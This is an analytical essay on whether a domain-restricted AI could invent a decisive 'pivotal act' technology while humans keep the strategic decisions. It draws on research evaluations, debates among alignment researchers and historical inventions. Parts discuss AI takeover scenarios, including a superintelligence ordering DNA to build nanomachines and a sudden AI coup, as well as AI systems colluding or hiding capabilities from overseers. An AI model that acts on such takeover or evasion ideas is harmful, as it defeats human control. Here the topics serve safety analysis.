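The most careful measurement of how well AI chooses experiments comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave language models eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data for a new model. The models only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate, fixed AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful GPU. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

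A model's efficiency multiplier is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results doubled about every 14.6 months.

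The models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness would matter more in a laboratory, because lamps dim and samples get contaminated.

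Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some followed standard recipes, others combined published methods, and a few changed a method's structure. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. But none of the human experts' submissions did either, so the lack of new components may be due as much to the problems, which had to be solved in 40 computing hours, as to the limits of AI.

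When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The models responded by building their own tests. TasteVal does not measure the choice of which problem to work on, and its experiments give clear scores quickly. Physical invention often requires choosing the problem, and its experiments often don't give quick, clear scores. The results also come from general models, so they can't show how well a system trained only on chemistry would choose experiments.

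### Ideas that wait for a test

In most sciences, someone still has to run the experiments, however well they are chosen. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% said that theirs had shrunk.

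In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend over a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall notes that the survey recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and mostly limited to chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

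Suppose a project takes six months of design and analysis and four months of laboratory work. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 months instead of ten. Making the first part instantaneous would save only another 0.6 months. To save more time than that, the team would need faster tests or fewer of them. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can help even where physical tests limit the speed of research, because it can check a hypothesis against far more past results than any person could and so improve the next experiment.

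Scientists seem to decide much of what to test themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to suggest broad directions, but for a specific research question they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. People working with a restricted inventor would have to divide the work similarly, and their backlog suggests they would have plenty of proposals to choose from.

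### Whether a better designer could skip the experiments

A much more capable AI might avoid the bottleneck by predicting the results of most experiments. Yudkowsky has long thought this possible for nanotechnology. In a scenario from 2008, a superintelligence works out which proteins would do what it wants, orders the DNA from commercial laboratories and gets somebody to mix the products. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that builds better ones.

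*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that nobody has the data needed to build nanobots on the first try. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have studied every component thoroughly. Nanomachines have no such well-studied components yet. Exact simulations would take too much computing, so designers would have to measure how the actual molecules behave. The essay concludes that an AI would need years of help from excellent human laboratories.

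Yudkowsky replied that people once argued the same way about protein folding. In 2008 he had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve it for proteins chosen to fold predictably, but AlphaFold 2 later solved it for natural proteins in general. He found it hard to believe that a superintelligence could not find a few predictable routes to molecular machines.

AlphaFold is good evidence that people underestimate what a model can predict, but weaker evidence that a designer can do without experiments, because AlphaFold learned from experimental results. A defender of Yudkowsky's view offered another comparison, with someone in the 1500s who insists that we can never know what the Sun is made of because nobody can fetch a sample. Astronomers did find out from sunlight, but only after chemists had heated known elements in a laboratory and recorded which colours each one gives off.

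The same defender made the stronger argument that a designer can choose to build only from molecules whose behavior it can predict. Another commenter added that only the basic parts need simulations that take a lot of computation. Once engineers understand a transistor, they can design a circuit without simulating the electrons in each transistor. The experiments with carbon on silicon partly support this, because the tool the researchers designed with a wide margin worked as expected.

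Accurate prediction helps less when many predictions must all be right. If a machine depends on 20 reactions and the designer is 95% sure of each, it has a 36% chance of working. Trying ten different designs with those odds at once would give a 99% chance that at least one works, provided their errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same faulty simulation, they may well all fail, and only a measurement would reveal the fault.

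Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 AI research experiments, given the results of earlier ones. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from simply guessing that the score wouldn't change and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the present trend, the best models would close 90% of that gap by about October 2030. In a separate trial, the researchers made a model keep thinking while its experiments ran. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range included no gain. More thought can therefore probably replace some experiments, but these models could learn from clean records of closely related experiments, and nobody has such records for molecular machines.

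A restricted inventor would be easier to manage if it needed few experiments. People could do a dozen by hand and consider the purpose of each, but they couldn't do that for 36,000. The essay on nanobots argues that the need for laboratories is a safeguard because it would give people years to study a powerful AI before it could do without them. It also warns that this safeguard could fail if a team had decided to use nanobots for a pivotal act, because the team might carry out any physical step the AI asked for.

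## Choosing which technology to build

A team that carries out whatever steps its AI specifies has handed over strategic decisions as well as the engineering. Some supporters of a domain-restricted inventor propose a stricter division of labour, in which people would decide what technology would change the situation and how to use it, and the AI would only design it. The AI would then not need to reason about governments, rivals or voters.

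### Skill at technology and skill at strategy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these two skills in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about AI far more capable than people. He listed six abilities, each of which would be a "superpower" if an AI were much better at it than the rest of civilisation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists them as improving one's own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom used technology research to mean designing advanced technologies and working out how to develop them. He used strategy to mean planning, forecasting and setting priorities to reach a distant goal, even against intelligent opponents.

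Bostrom thought an engineering AI could conceivably be superhuman at technology research and have no other skills. Users would describe a molecular machine in fairly abstract terms, and the AI would design it and perhaps plan how to develop it from existing biotechnology. But he suspected that such an AI might need broader abilities to interpret requests, predict how a design would behave in real use, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials. People could easily obtain the materials themselves, but it would be harder for them to remove the need for interpretation, because a request that leaves nothing to interpret is already close to a design.

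One reader of the guide worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it well enough to gather trillions of dollars. Another replied that before that happened, the world would close its electronic stock markets and make buyers sign on paper in person. If so, the AI's skill would be worth much less than its owners expected, unless one of them had foreseen how governments would react.

Bostrom also gave a reason to think that human strategy might be good enough. A human thought of the plan in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario of mail-order DNA, and only designing the proteins takes superhuman ability. This is mildly encouraging, but nobody has tried the plan, and it ends once the machines exist. A team that wanted to stop others from building dangerous AI would still have to make most of its strategic decisions after that.

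For the division of labour to work, people have to be able to do four things:

1. name a technology that would be enough to end the danger;
2. specify it without already knowing the design;
3. check the design they get back;
4. deploy the technology themselves.

### Naming a technology that would be enough

On 8 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an AI that outputs only the outline of a plan. Yudkowsky asked why people hadn't already come up with such a plan if they could follow it. He expected that a plan simple enough for people to find wouldn't save the world.

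This question is worth asking whenever an AI is supposed to supply the strategy. It is easier to answer when the AI supplies only the engineering, because an obvious plan can still be impossible for lack of one part. A general in 1903 could have planned to photograph an enemy's whole territory from orbit, but had no rocket, and better strategic thinking would not have produced one.

Yudkowsky made a similar point to Ngo later that day. He said that a large enough pivotal act requires someone noticeably better than humans at nanoengineering, and that this was why he wasn't gathering the smartest people he could find to do it directly. If engineering skill is what people lack, they may already be able to name the technology. But Yudkowsky didn't disclose the act he preferred, so nobody else can check whether this is true of it.

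A reader raised the same problem in the comments on *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), a post in which Drexler disputed the common view that several superintelligent systems would inevitably work together against people. Commenters were discussing the idea of having a narrow AI design nanotechnology. The reader had always taken nanotechnology as a stand-in for whatever an advanced AI might invent, and thought it made a poor practical plan. The reader asked how anyone knew that the technologies for a pivotal act could be designed without thinking about minds.

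Yudkowsky answered with an argument from physics. Living things already contain molecular machines, but their proteins stay folded mainly through weak attractions between atoms. Engineers could instead build with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons and hold together much more strongly. He thought this and the existing design work were grounds to be very confident that people can make things that are to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds. He added that Drexler surely agreed.

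If Yudkowsky is right, powerful molecular machines are possible, and a designer can work out their parts without any psychology, since the strength of a bond doesn't depend on what anyone believes. His answer doesn't settle whether such machines would be enough for a pivotal act, or whether an AI could design ones that would be enough without thinking about people. The reader replied that machines that copy themselves blindly seem clearly possible, given bacteria, but that machines that specifically seek out computer chips might be a completely different challenge. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky always left out the intermediate steps and the large amount of labour, probably by robots, that they would take.

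The reader's distinction matters because blind copying would only cause a disaster. To be useful, the machines have to affect some objects and spare others, and whether to spare an object usually depends on what people do with it.

Other candidate technologies require knowledge of minds. Ngo suggested monitoring all potential AGI projects as a possible pivotal act, and Bostrom noted that reliable lie detectors would make it much easier to monitor secret projects. Designing a lie detector would require studying how people lie. Whether a domain-restricted AI could invent something decisive therefore depends on which technology people ask for, and they have reason to prefer one that lets the AI ignore as many subjects as possible. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the first usable alignment method would probably consist 98% of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't absolutely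 need.

### From a fibre to a machine that hunts

People often specify things they couldn't design. An airline, for example, can order an aircraft by its range and number of seats. The forum post *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* describes how an AI might work from such a specification. The user draws a boundary around part of the AI's model of the world and describes only what should cross it, without needing to know what is inside. For a fusion power plant, water goes in, and helium and electricity come out. The AI replaces everything inside the boundary with this simple description, predicts what would follow, and searches for actions that would make the real contents behave the same way.

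One reply to the post listed the remaining problems. The description has to keep its meaning as the AI's model of the world changes, the AI has to pursue that goal and no other, and the goal has to be safe to pursue. A description in terms of water, helium and electricity leaves out radiation, waste heat and effects on the neighbours, so the user has to think of each and add it.

The list can be short for a material. Suppose people want a fibre with a strength of at least 10 gigapascals, somewhat more than the best commercial carbon fibre, and a density below 2 grams per cubic centimetre. A laboratory can test its strength by pulling a sample until it breaks. The AI needs no information about people, although somebody should check whether dust from the fibre would harm people's lungs.

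A cheap power source is harder to specify. Someone might ask for a generator that produces 10 kilowatts, costs less than $1,000 and runs in a garage. The cost depends on wages, suppliers and safety rules, but people can replace these with a list of permitted materials and their prices. The generator's owner may also skip maintenance, store boxes against the air vent or open the case. Engineers need to know how owners behave to turn these risks into physical requirements, such as a safe shutdown when the vent is blocked.

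A machine that finds and disables one type of hardware anywhere in the world, as in the GPU example, needs more than a physical description of its target. If there are 10 million targets among 10 billion other devices, a machine that wrongly attacks one in a thousand of the others will disable 10 million of them, as many as it was meant to disable. Some of these mistakes matter much more than others, because the same chip might run a video game in one building and a hospital scanner in another. The owners of the targets will also move them, hide them or buy something different.

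The United States and Israel reportedly made the computer worm Stuxnet for a much smaller task of this kind, wrecking Iranian uranium centrifuges. It spread to more than 100,000 computers but did damage only when it found particular industrial controllers connected to motors running at centrifuge speeds. Its makers had to know what equipment the plant used, and because the plant had no internet connection, they relied on people to carry the worm in on portable drives. By one estimate it broke about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, and Iran replaced them.

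| | Strong fibre | Cheap generator | Machine that disables one type of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 10 gigapascals, under 2 grams per cubic centimetre | 10 kilowatts, under $1,000, runs in a garage | Disables every device of that type and nothing else |
| Test | Break a sample | Run it, then try to misuse it | Small trials in a sealed space; the full test is the real use |
| Knowledge of people | Almost none | Prices, careless owners, malicious owners | What each device is for, and how owners and governments will respond |
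| How it could meet the specification and still go wrong | Its dust causes disease | Someone makes it into a weapon | Owners switch to another type of hardware |

Even for the third machine, people could keep some of the psychology away from the AI by predicting the target owners' responses themselves. Suppose the AI uses physics to calculate how well two designs would work. Design A disables 95% of targets in the open but only 20% of those behind metal shielding, while design B disables 80% of both. People then estimate what share of the targets the owners will shield, so the AI doesn't need a model of the owners. B is better if that share is more than a fifth. For example, A disables 87.5% of all targets if owners shield 10% of them, but only 57.5% if they shield half.

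This works only for responses that somebody thought of in advance. If the owners switch to a chip that neither design recognises, people can write a new specification and wait for a new machine, which may take too long. Or they can ask at the start for a machine that succeeds whatever the owners do. To meet that request, the AI would have to predict what intelligent opponents will do, which Bostrom counted as strategy, so it would be doing much of the strategic work even though people had chosen the goal.

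### A correct design that nobody should have published

A design can also be exactly what people asked for and still cause a disaster. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines someone asking a future version of GPT for a cheap, simple fusion generator that they can build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and they put the plans online. Other people then notice that the design is easy to turn into a bomb, which lets anyone build a thermonuclear weapon at home. The AI would have told the person about this danger if asked, but they didn't think to ask.

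Nobody in this story deceives anyone or tries to seize power, so it would turn out the same if the AI knew nothing about people. Wentworth pointed out that no one can take back published information. He also argued that people can't be relied on to ask the right questions about systems too complicated for them to understand, which are the systems they would want a powerful AI for. He concluded that the more complicated the problems an AI can handle, the more it needs its own model of what people want. A domain restriction would withhold that model, so a restricted AI might understand the physics of the bomb perfectly without knowing that anyone would object to one.

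One commenter replied that a design is rarely the only obstacle. A truck driver built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources as a hobby, but nobody can set off such a copy without highly enriched uranium. This suggests that a design is safer to release if it depends on a material that governments can control. Another reader said that the story would be the same if a human inventor had spent years on the generator. If so, ordinary measures might help, such as teaching inventors to look for unintended uses.

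Human inventors have made this kind of mistake. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors were looking for a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable, and chlorofluorocarbons met both requirements well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases are stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where they would destroy ozone. Nobody in 1928 had asked what the gases would do there. That is a question about chemistry, so an AI that knew only chemistry might have answered it if someone had asked.

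People could also ask the question about the bomb in physical terms: how much energy could the generator release in a thousandth of a second if someone changed any three of its parts? Once someone has thought of this question, people can ask it about every later design. The AI would have to search for the bomb to answer, so its owners should have it return only the amount of energy, not the modified plans.

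Wentworth thought it much safer for an AI's designers to deal with a hazard once than to rely on users to remember it every time. If users have a 1% chance of overlooking something crucial in each design, the chance that they do so at least once in a hundred designs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A commenter objected that people learn, and that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries. If the chance of a mistake starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each new design, the total risk stays below 10% however many designs there are. A team that wants a single decisive invention has fewer chances to go wrong, but it would be judging an unfamiliar technology with no earlier accidents to learn from.

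Another suggestion was that the AI should keep talking to its users until it believed they understood what the invention would do to society. That might well have prevented the disaster in the story, but it requires modelling people, so a domain-restricted AI couldn't do it.

### Checking the design

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, rejected the idea that people couldn't check what a powerful AI proposed. He wrote that checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field of research and development. In arithmetic, for example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is a solution.

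Christiano's claim is convincing when a single demonstration is enough, as it is for the strength of a fibre. It is much less convincing when people need to show that something will never happen. They can show that a generator works by running it, but to show that nobody can turn it into a weapon, they have to consider every possible change. If the generator has 50 parts and each has ten alternatives, there are 19.6 million ways to replace three parts. Checking the design then requires a search too, which may be harder than creating the design was.

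Sometimes one calculation covers all the possibilities. Suppose a 10-kilowatt generator turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity and never holds more than one second's worth of fuel. That fuel contains 25 kilojoules, about as much energy as six grams of TNT, and rearranging the parts cannot release more. Someone could still try to load more fuel, so people would have to closely examine the part of the design that limits the fuel, but they could ignore most of the 19.6 million changes.

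People could also give the search to other AI systems. Drexler argues that people can prevent such systems from colluding. His argument doesn't assume that their intelligence is limited, so it would apply to general AI as well as to specialists. One commenter found the argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but expected two very capable systems in a debate to collude. The commenter also recommended algorithms in which a clever AI only suggests where to look and a simpler program proves each result, so that a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false answer.

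These methods suit the fibre and much of the generator. They can confirm that the machine that searches for hardware will recognise a particular chip, but no calculation can bound what the chip's owners or their governments might do.

### Using the technology

Even with a sound design, people still have to build the technology and use it. In a discussion of pivotal acts, one engineer estimated that thinking of a solution had been less than 1% of the effort on the hardware and software systems they had worked on. The rest was finding out why things didn't work and fixing them. Electronic parts often took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. If a new factory needed five rounds of redesign, each with a 15-week wait, the waits alone would take 75 weeks, which is most of the longest time Yudkowsky thought the leading groups might have.

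People can also own a decisive technology without knowing how to use it. Bostrom's example is the United States, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not find a way to end the danger they posed. Some prominent intellectuals, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the country to threaten war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1946 the government instead offered to hand nuclear technology over to an international agency. Stalin refused because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union there, and an arms race followed.

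A greater technological lead might have made the decision easier. Bostrom imagined a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, and thought it would be far more tempted to act. People can therefore make up for weak strategy with stronger technology, but then they need a much more capable AI to invent it, and such an AI is harder to keep restricted to one domain.

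*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* objects on political grounds that a company able to take away the world's most powerful computers could also impose any other rules it liked. Governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond. He considered ordinary efforts to influence policy more promising, although he agreed that success would be historically unusual.

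Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it would give people power and make it easy for them to build dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI ever escapes control. A restriction that worked perfectly would not remove this danger, since the AI's owners would still get the invention.

Leaving the decision to a group of people offers some protection, because they have to worry about each other. Bostrom described a hundred conspirators, sixty of whom could push out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then push out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each of the hundred therefore has a reason to keep to established rules. A single AI would not have to worry about being pushed out by its partners. But the caution that stops people from seizing power might also stop them from carrying out a pivotal act.

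### Whether one invention would still be decisive

Christiano also doubted that any single system would get the chance to overpower humanity with nanotechnology. He argued that other AI systems would first either kill people by less exotic means or transform research and development. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which discourages systems from hiding what they can do. An AI that can develop molecular machines should therefore come after others that did something slightly less impressive. He expected the first projects to develop such machines to be large collaborations between many people and AI systems trained on smaller tasks with quick feedback.

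In this view, no one has to find a single sufficient technology. Well-behaved AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by showing people convincingly what badly behaved AI would do, and by using up opportunities that badly behaved AI could otherwise exploit to grow.

Yudkowsky expected nearly the opposite. He thought economic growth would stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He told Ngo that there would probably be less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world. Christiano also thought the transition could be fast. He thought the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, and that a sudden AI coup was quite possible.

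Events up to December 2026 fit the first part of Christiano's prediction, because AI has changed how scientists work and nobody has a nanosystem. We can't tell from them whether these changes will make the world harder to overpower by the time somebody builds one. Another critic of Yudkowsky argued that they will, because people can foresee attacks with nanotechnology and will prepare for them, but this requires somebody to build the defences in time.

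Faster research would also make the strategic choice harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a century of progress happening in a decade, and lists radar, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb among the results of the last hundred years. At that speed, thirty years' worth of new technology would appear during a three-year project. A planner who chose a decisive weapon in 1925, for delivery in 1955, would not have known about nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938. The owners of a restricted AI would have to keep reconsidering what to ask it for and keep track of what everyone else was building.

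## How broad the expertise behind past decisive inventions was

Few past inventions changed the world as much as a pivotal act would have to, but the projects behind those that came closest employed specialists from many fields. People who doubt that a domain-restricted AI could invent anything decisive can cite this history as evidence that such inventions take broad knowledge. The strength of that evidence depends on what each specialist contributed and whether any one person had to know all the fields involved.

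### The Manhattan Project

In 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous amounts of energy. In 1939 he helped to draft a warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed. In their memorandum, they also argued that no shelter would protect a city and that the best reply to such a bomb would be the threat to use another. The first people to understand the technology were therefore also among the first to consider what governments should do with it.

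The Manhattan Project's largest problem was making enough fissile material. By the figures in *The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the project cost about $1.9 billion, and more than four fifths of that went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons, accounted for about 4%.

The chemical company DuPont built reactors at Hanford, Washington, to turn uranium into plutonium. Eugene Wigner's group of physicists in Chicago had designed a reactor with 1,500 fuel channels, which was enough by their calculations. DuPont's engineers were used to new plants going wrong and insisted on another 504. In September 1944 the first reactor started, ran for some hours and then slowly shut down. The physicists worked out that a form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing the neutrons that kept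 the reaction going. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power to make the effect obvious. Fuel in the extra channels supplied enough neutrons to keep the reactor running.

DuPont's engineers had not predicted the xenon, but they had learned from building chemical plants to leave room for surprises, much like the wide margins Drexler recommends. An AI that knew only nuclear physics might not have had this habit, but learning it doesn't require psychology or politics.

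Hanford also needed chemists to separate the plutonium, metallurgists to seal the fuel in metal cans, doctors to set limits on radiation exposure, and managers to house and feed some 45,000 construction workers. The managers could do their work without knowing nuclear physics, but they had to understand people.

### Ammonia from air

The chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists found a way to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. He reached this conclusion by comparing harvests, population growth and Chile's remaining nitrate deposits, so choosing the problem required knowledge of farming and trade as well as chemistry.

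Fritz Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol solved the central problem in Karlsruhe, Germany. One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen combine into two of ammonia, so high pressure favours the product. At 500 degrees Celsius, the mixture settles at about 0.1% ammonia under ordinary pressure but about 18% at 200 times that pressure. Lower temperatures would raise the share of ammonia further, but the reaction would be too slow without a catalyst. In July 1909 Haber showed the chemical company BASF a small apparatus that made about 125 millilitres of ammonia an hour. It used osmium as the catalyst, and the world's supply of osmium was only about 100 kilograms.

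Vaclav Smil describes in *Enriching the Earth* (2001) how BASF turned ammonia synthesis into an industry. Alwin Mittasch's group built small reactors that let them swap catalysts quickly, and by 1912 they had done about 6,500 tests on 2,500 substances. Pure iron worked poorly, but an iron ore from Sweden worked very well, so they tried adding small amounts of other substances to iron. They could not have predicted from theory which substances to add. More than sixty years later, Gerhard Ertl worked out in detail how the catalyst works.

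A robot running Bayesian optimisation could do much of Mittasch's job today. It would help less with the other problem, which was that the steel reactors burst after about 80 hours. Carl Bosch, who led the project and had studied metallurgy before chemistry, had the burst tubes examined. Hot hydrogen was entering the steel and removing the carbon that made it strong. Bosch put a thin lining of soft iron inside a strong steel shell and drilled small holes in the shell so that hydrogen passing through the lining could escape. The lining had little carbon to lose, and the shell, which held the pressure, barely touched the hydrogen.

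Someone looking only for better catalysts would not have found this solution. But Bosch needed to know about steel, not people, to find it, and a system trained on all of physical science could in principle have had that knowledge.

### Radar and the cavity magnetron

In early 1935 Britain's Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a radio research station, whether a radio beam could injure a pilot. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it couldn't. Wilkins also remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed aircraft disturbing radio reception, and suggested using reflected radio waves to detect aircraft. Within weeks, he and Watson-Watt had detected a bomber about eight miles away.

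The Air Ministry asked about an impossible weapon, and the useful answer was to a question it had not asked. An AI that did only what its specification required would have reported that the beam was too weak and stopped there.

Defending against bombers also took more than detecting them. In 1936 Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the Air Ministry, arranged trials in which controllers on the ground practised directing fighters towards bombers, using stand-in information because the radar stations were not ready. The Royal Air Force then built a network of telephone lines and plotting rooms that combined reports from many stations. This work depended more on how people behave than any other work in the four cases, because a radar reading is useless if the controller misunderstands it or gets it too late.

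The early radar stations used long waves and huge masts. To fit radar into an aircraft, engineers needed waves about ten centimetres long, and nobody in Britain could produce them with enough power. John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, solved this in February 1940 with the cavity magnetron, which combined parts of two existing devices. It was a copper block in which electrons circled past a ring of hollows and set up strong radio waves. Their first magnetron produced about 400 watts, and by that summer engineers at Britain's General Electric Company had made a sealed version that produced pulses of more than ten kilowatts.

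Physicists did not fully understand how the magnetron worked. It sometimes jumped from one frequency to another, until James Sayers found in 1941 that wiring alternate segments together prevented this. By then Tizard had taken a magnetron to the United States, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up a laboratory that grew to nearly 4,000 people and designed radar sets for ships, aircraft and guns.

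Soviet engineers had built similar tubes by 1937 and published a description in 1940, but the Soviet Union did not develop radar around them in time for the war. So a small group could invent the part, but developing useful radar from it took a far larger and broader organisation.

### Stealth aircraft

After Soviet-made missiles shot down many Israeli aircraft in 1973, American officials became interested in aircraft that radar could hardly detect. The Defense Department's research agency asked aircraft companies for proposals the next year.

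Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret development group, explains in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994) how the company won. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist there, had read a translation of a 1962 book by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev on how waves scatter from the edges of objects. The book was theoretical, and Ufimtsev had not written it to help hide aircraft. Overholser saw that its equations would let a computer predict how strongly a whole aircraft built from flat panels would reflect radar. He and his colleagues wrote the program in about five weeks.

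The program simulated one physical property, which engineers could check by measurement, and contained no information about people. It is therefore an early example of a domain-restricted system doing much of the central work on a decisive military technology. But the aircraft it led to was so unstable that no pilot could fly it without a computer constantly correcting the controls. Lockheed needed specialists in aerodynamics, flight control, engines and materials to make it fly.

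Testing also brought surprises. When the engineers put a model on a pole to measure its reflection, the pole reflected more than the model, so they had to design a better pole before they could continue. Later, a few screws that stuck out slightly made an aircraft far easier to detect.

| | Who saw that it would matter | Who solved the central problem | Other fields it needed | What people learned by trial |
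|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Szilard, Frisch, Peierls | Physicists and DuPont's engineers | Chemistry, metallurgy, medicine, construction | That xenon stops a reactor |
| Ammonia | Crookes | Haber and Le Rossignol | Metallurgy, mechanical engineering | Which catalysts work, why steel bursts |
| Radar | Watson-Watt, Wilkins, Tizard | Randall and Boot | Electronics, telephone networks, training | How to keep magnetrons stable, how to direct fighters |
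| Stealth | American defence officials | Overholser's group, using Ufimtsev's theory | Aerodynamics, flight control, materials | How small flaws affect reflection |

Except at Hanford, a handful of people solved the central technical problem, using knowledge of physics, chemistry and engineering. Knowledge of governments, markets and soldiers mattered mostly in choosing the technology and putting it to use. This fits the proposal to leave strategy to people and engineering to an AI. It gives much less support to the idea of using an AI that knows only one science, because Bosch needed metallurgy and the physicists at Hanford needed the design margins DuPont had built into the reactor.

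### The burden of knowledge

Large teams of specialists have not always been the norm. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) proposes that teams grew because, as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, and if they specialize, they have to work in teams.

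Suppose an invention draws on four fields, each of which takes two years to learn. One person can learn them all in eight years. If each field later takes six years, one person would need 24, while four specialists could begin work after six. Jones tested this idea on records of American inventors and found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all risen over time. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more to learn.

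Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi measured the growth of teams in 19.9 million research papers and 2.1 million American patents. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.7 in 1975 to 2.3 in 2000. Even in mathematics, which doesn't require expensive equipment, the share of papers written by teams grew from 19% to 57%. Teams' papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as papers by single authors in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. By the end of the period, they were 6.3 times as likely to receive at least 1,000 citations. Excluding self-citations reduced the teams' advantage by only 5 to 10%.

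In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) examined 47,959 papers from six fields and estimated that teams continued to grow, by 37.3% between 2010 and 2022. Over that period, the papers' topics became slightly narrower, while the range of work they cited stayed about the same or widened a little. The researchers also reconstructed the earlier publications of a random sample of authors and found little change in how broad each author's work was. Among 959 authors with complete records, one standard deviation more experience in a paper's subject was associated with a citation score about 8% higher (95% confidence interval 2% to 15%). For broader experience, the estimate was about 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

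These results suggest that people with narrow knowledge can do excellent work if others supply the rest, which is encouraging for the idea of a restricted AI inventor. But the comparison between people and AI is limited. By Jones's explanation, people specialise because they can't learn everything in one lifetime, whereas a language model can read more in a few months of training than thousands of people could in their lifetimes. Restricting the model to one domain would give up that advantage.

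Some newer findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that inventors need to absorb a great deal first. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with a high proportion of authors who had never published before were more disruptive, whatever the size of the team. A paper is disruptive if later work cites it without also citing the papers it built on. The usual score is

D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

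where a is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, b the number that cite both it and its sources, and c the number that cite only its sources. If a is 30 and b and c are both 10, the score is 0.4. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* used the same measure on more than 42 million papers, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects. As teams grew from one member to 50, papers fell by 70 percentiles in disruption, patents by 30 and software by 50.

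Randall and Boot's work fits this pattern, since two people had the idea and thousands developed it. A small group with a restricted AI might therefore do the disruptive part. But the measure of disruption is based on how later authors cite a work, and a work can disrupt a small field without changing anything outside it.

### Unusual combinations

Overholser combined two bodies of knowledge that few people had connected. To find out whether this is typical of important work, Uzzi (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied 17.9 million papers with three colleagues. They treated each journal as a body of knowledge and looked at which journals appeared together in a paper's list of references. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper gave and received, to see how often each pair would appear by chance. The score for a pair is

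z = (actual count − average count by chance) ÷ standard deviation of the count by chance

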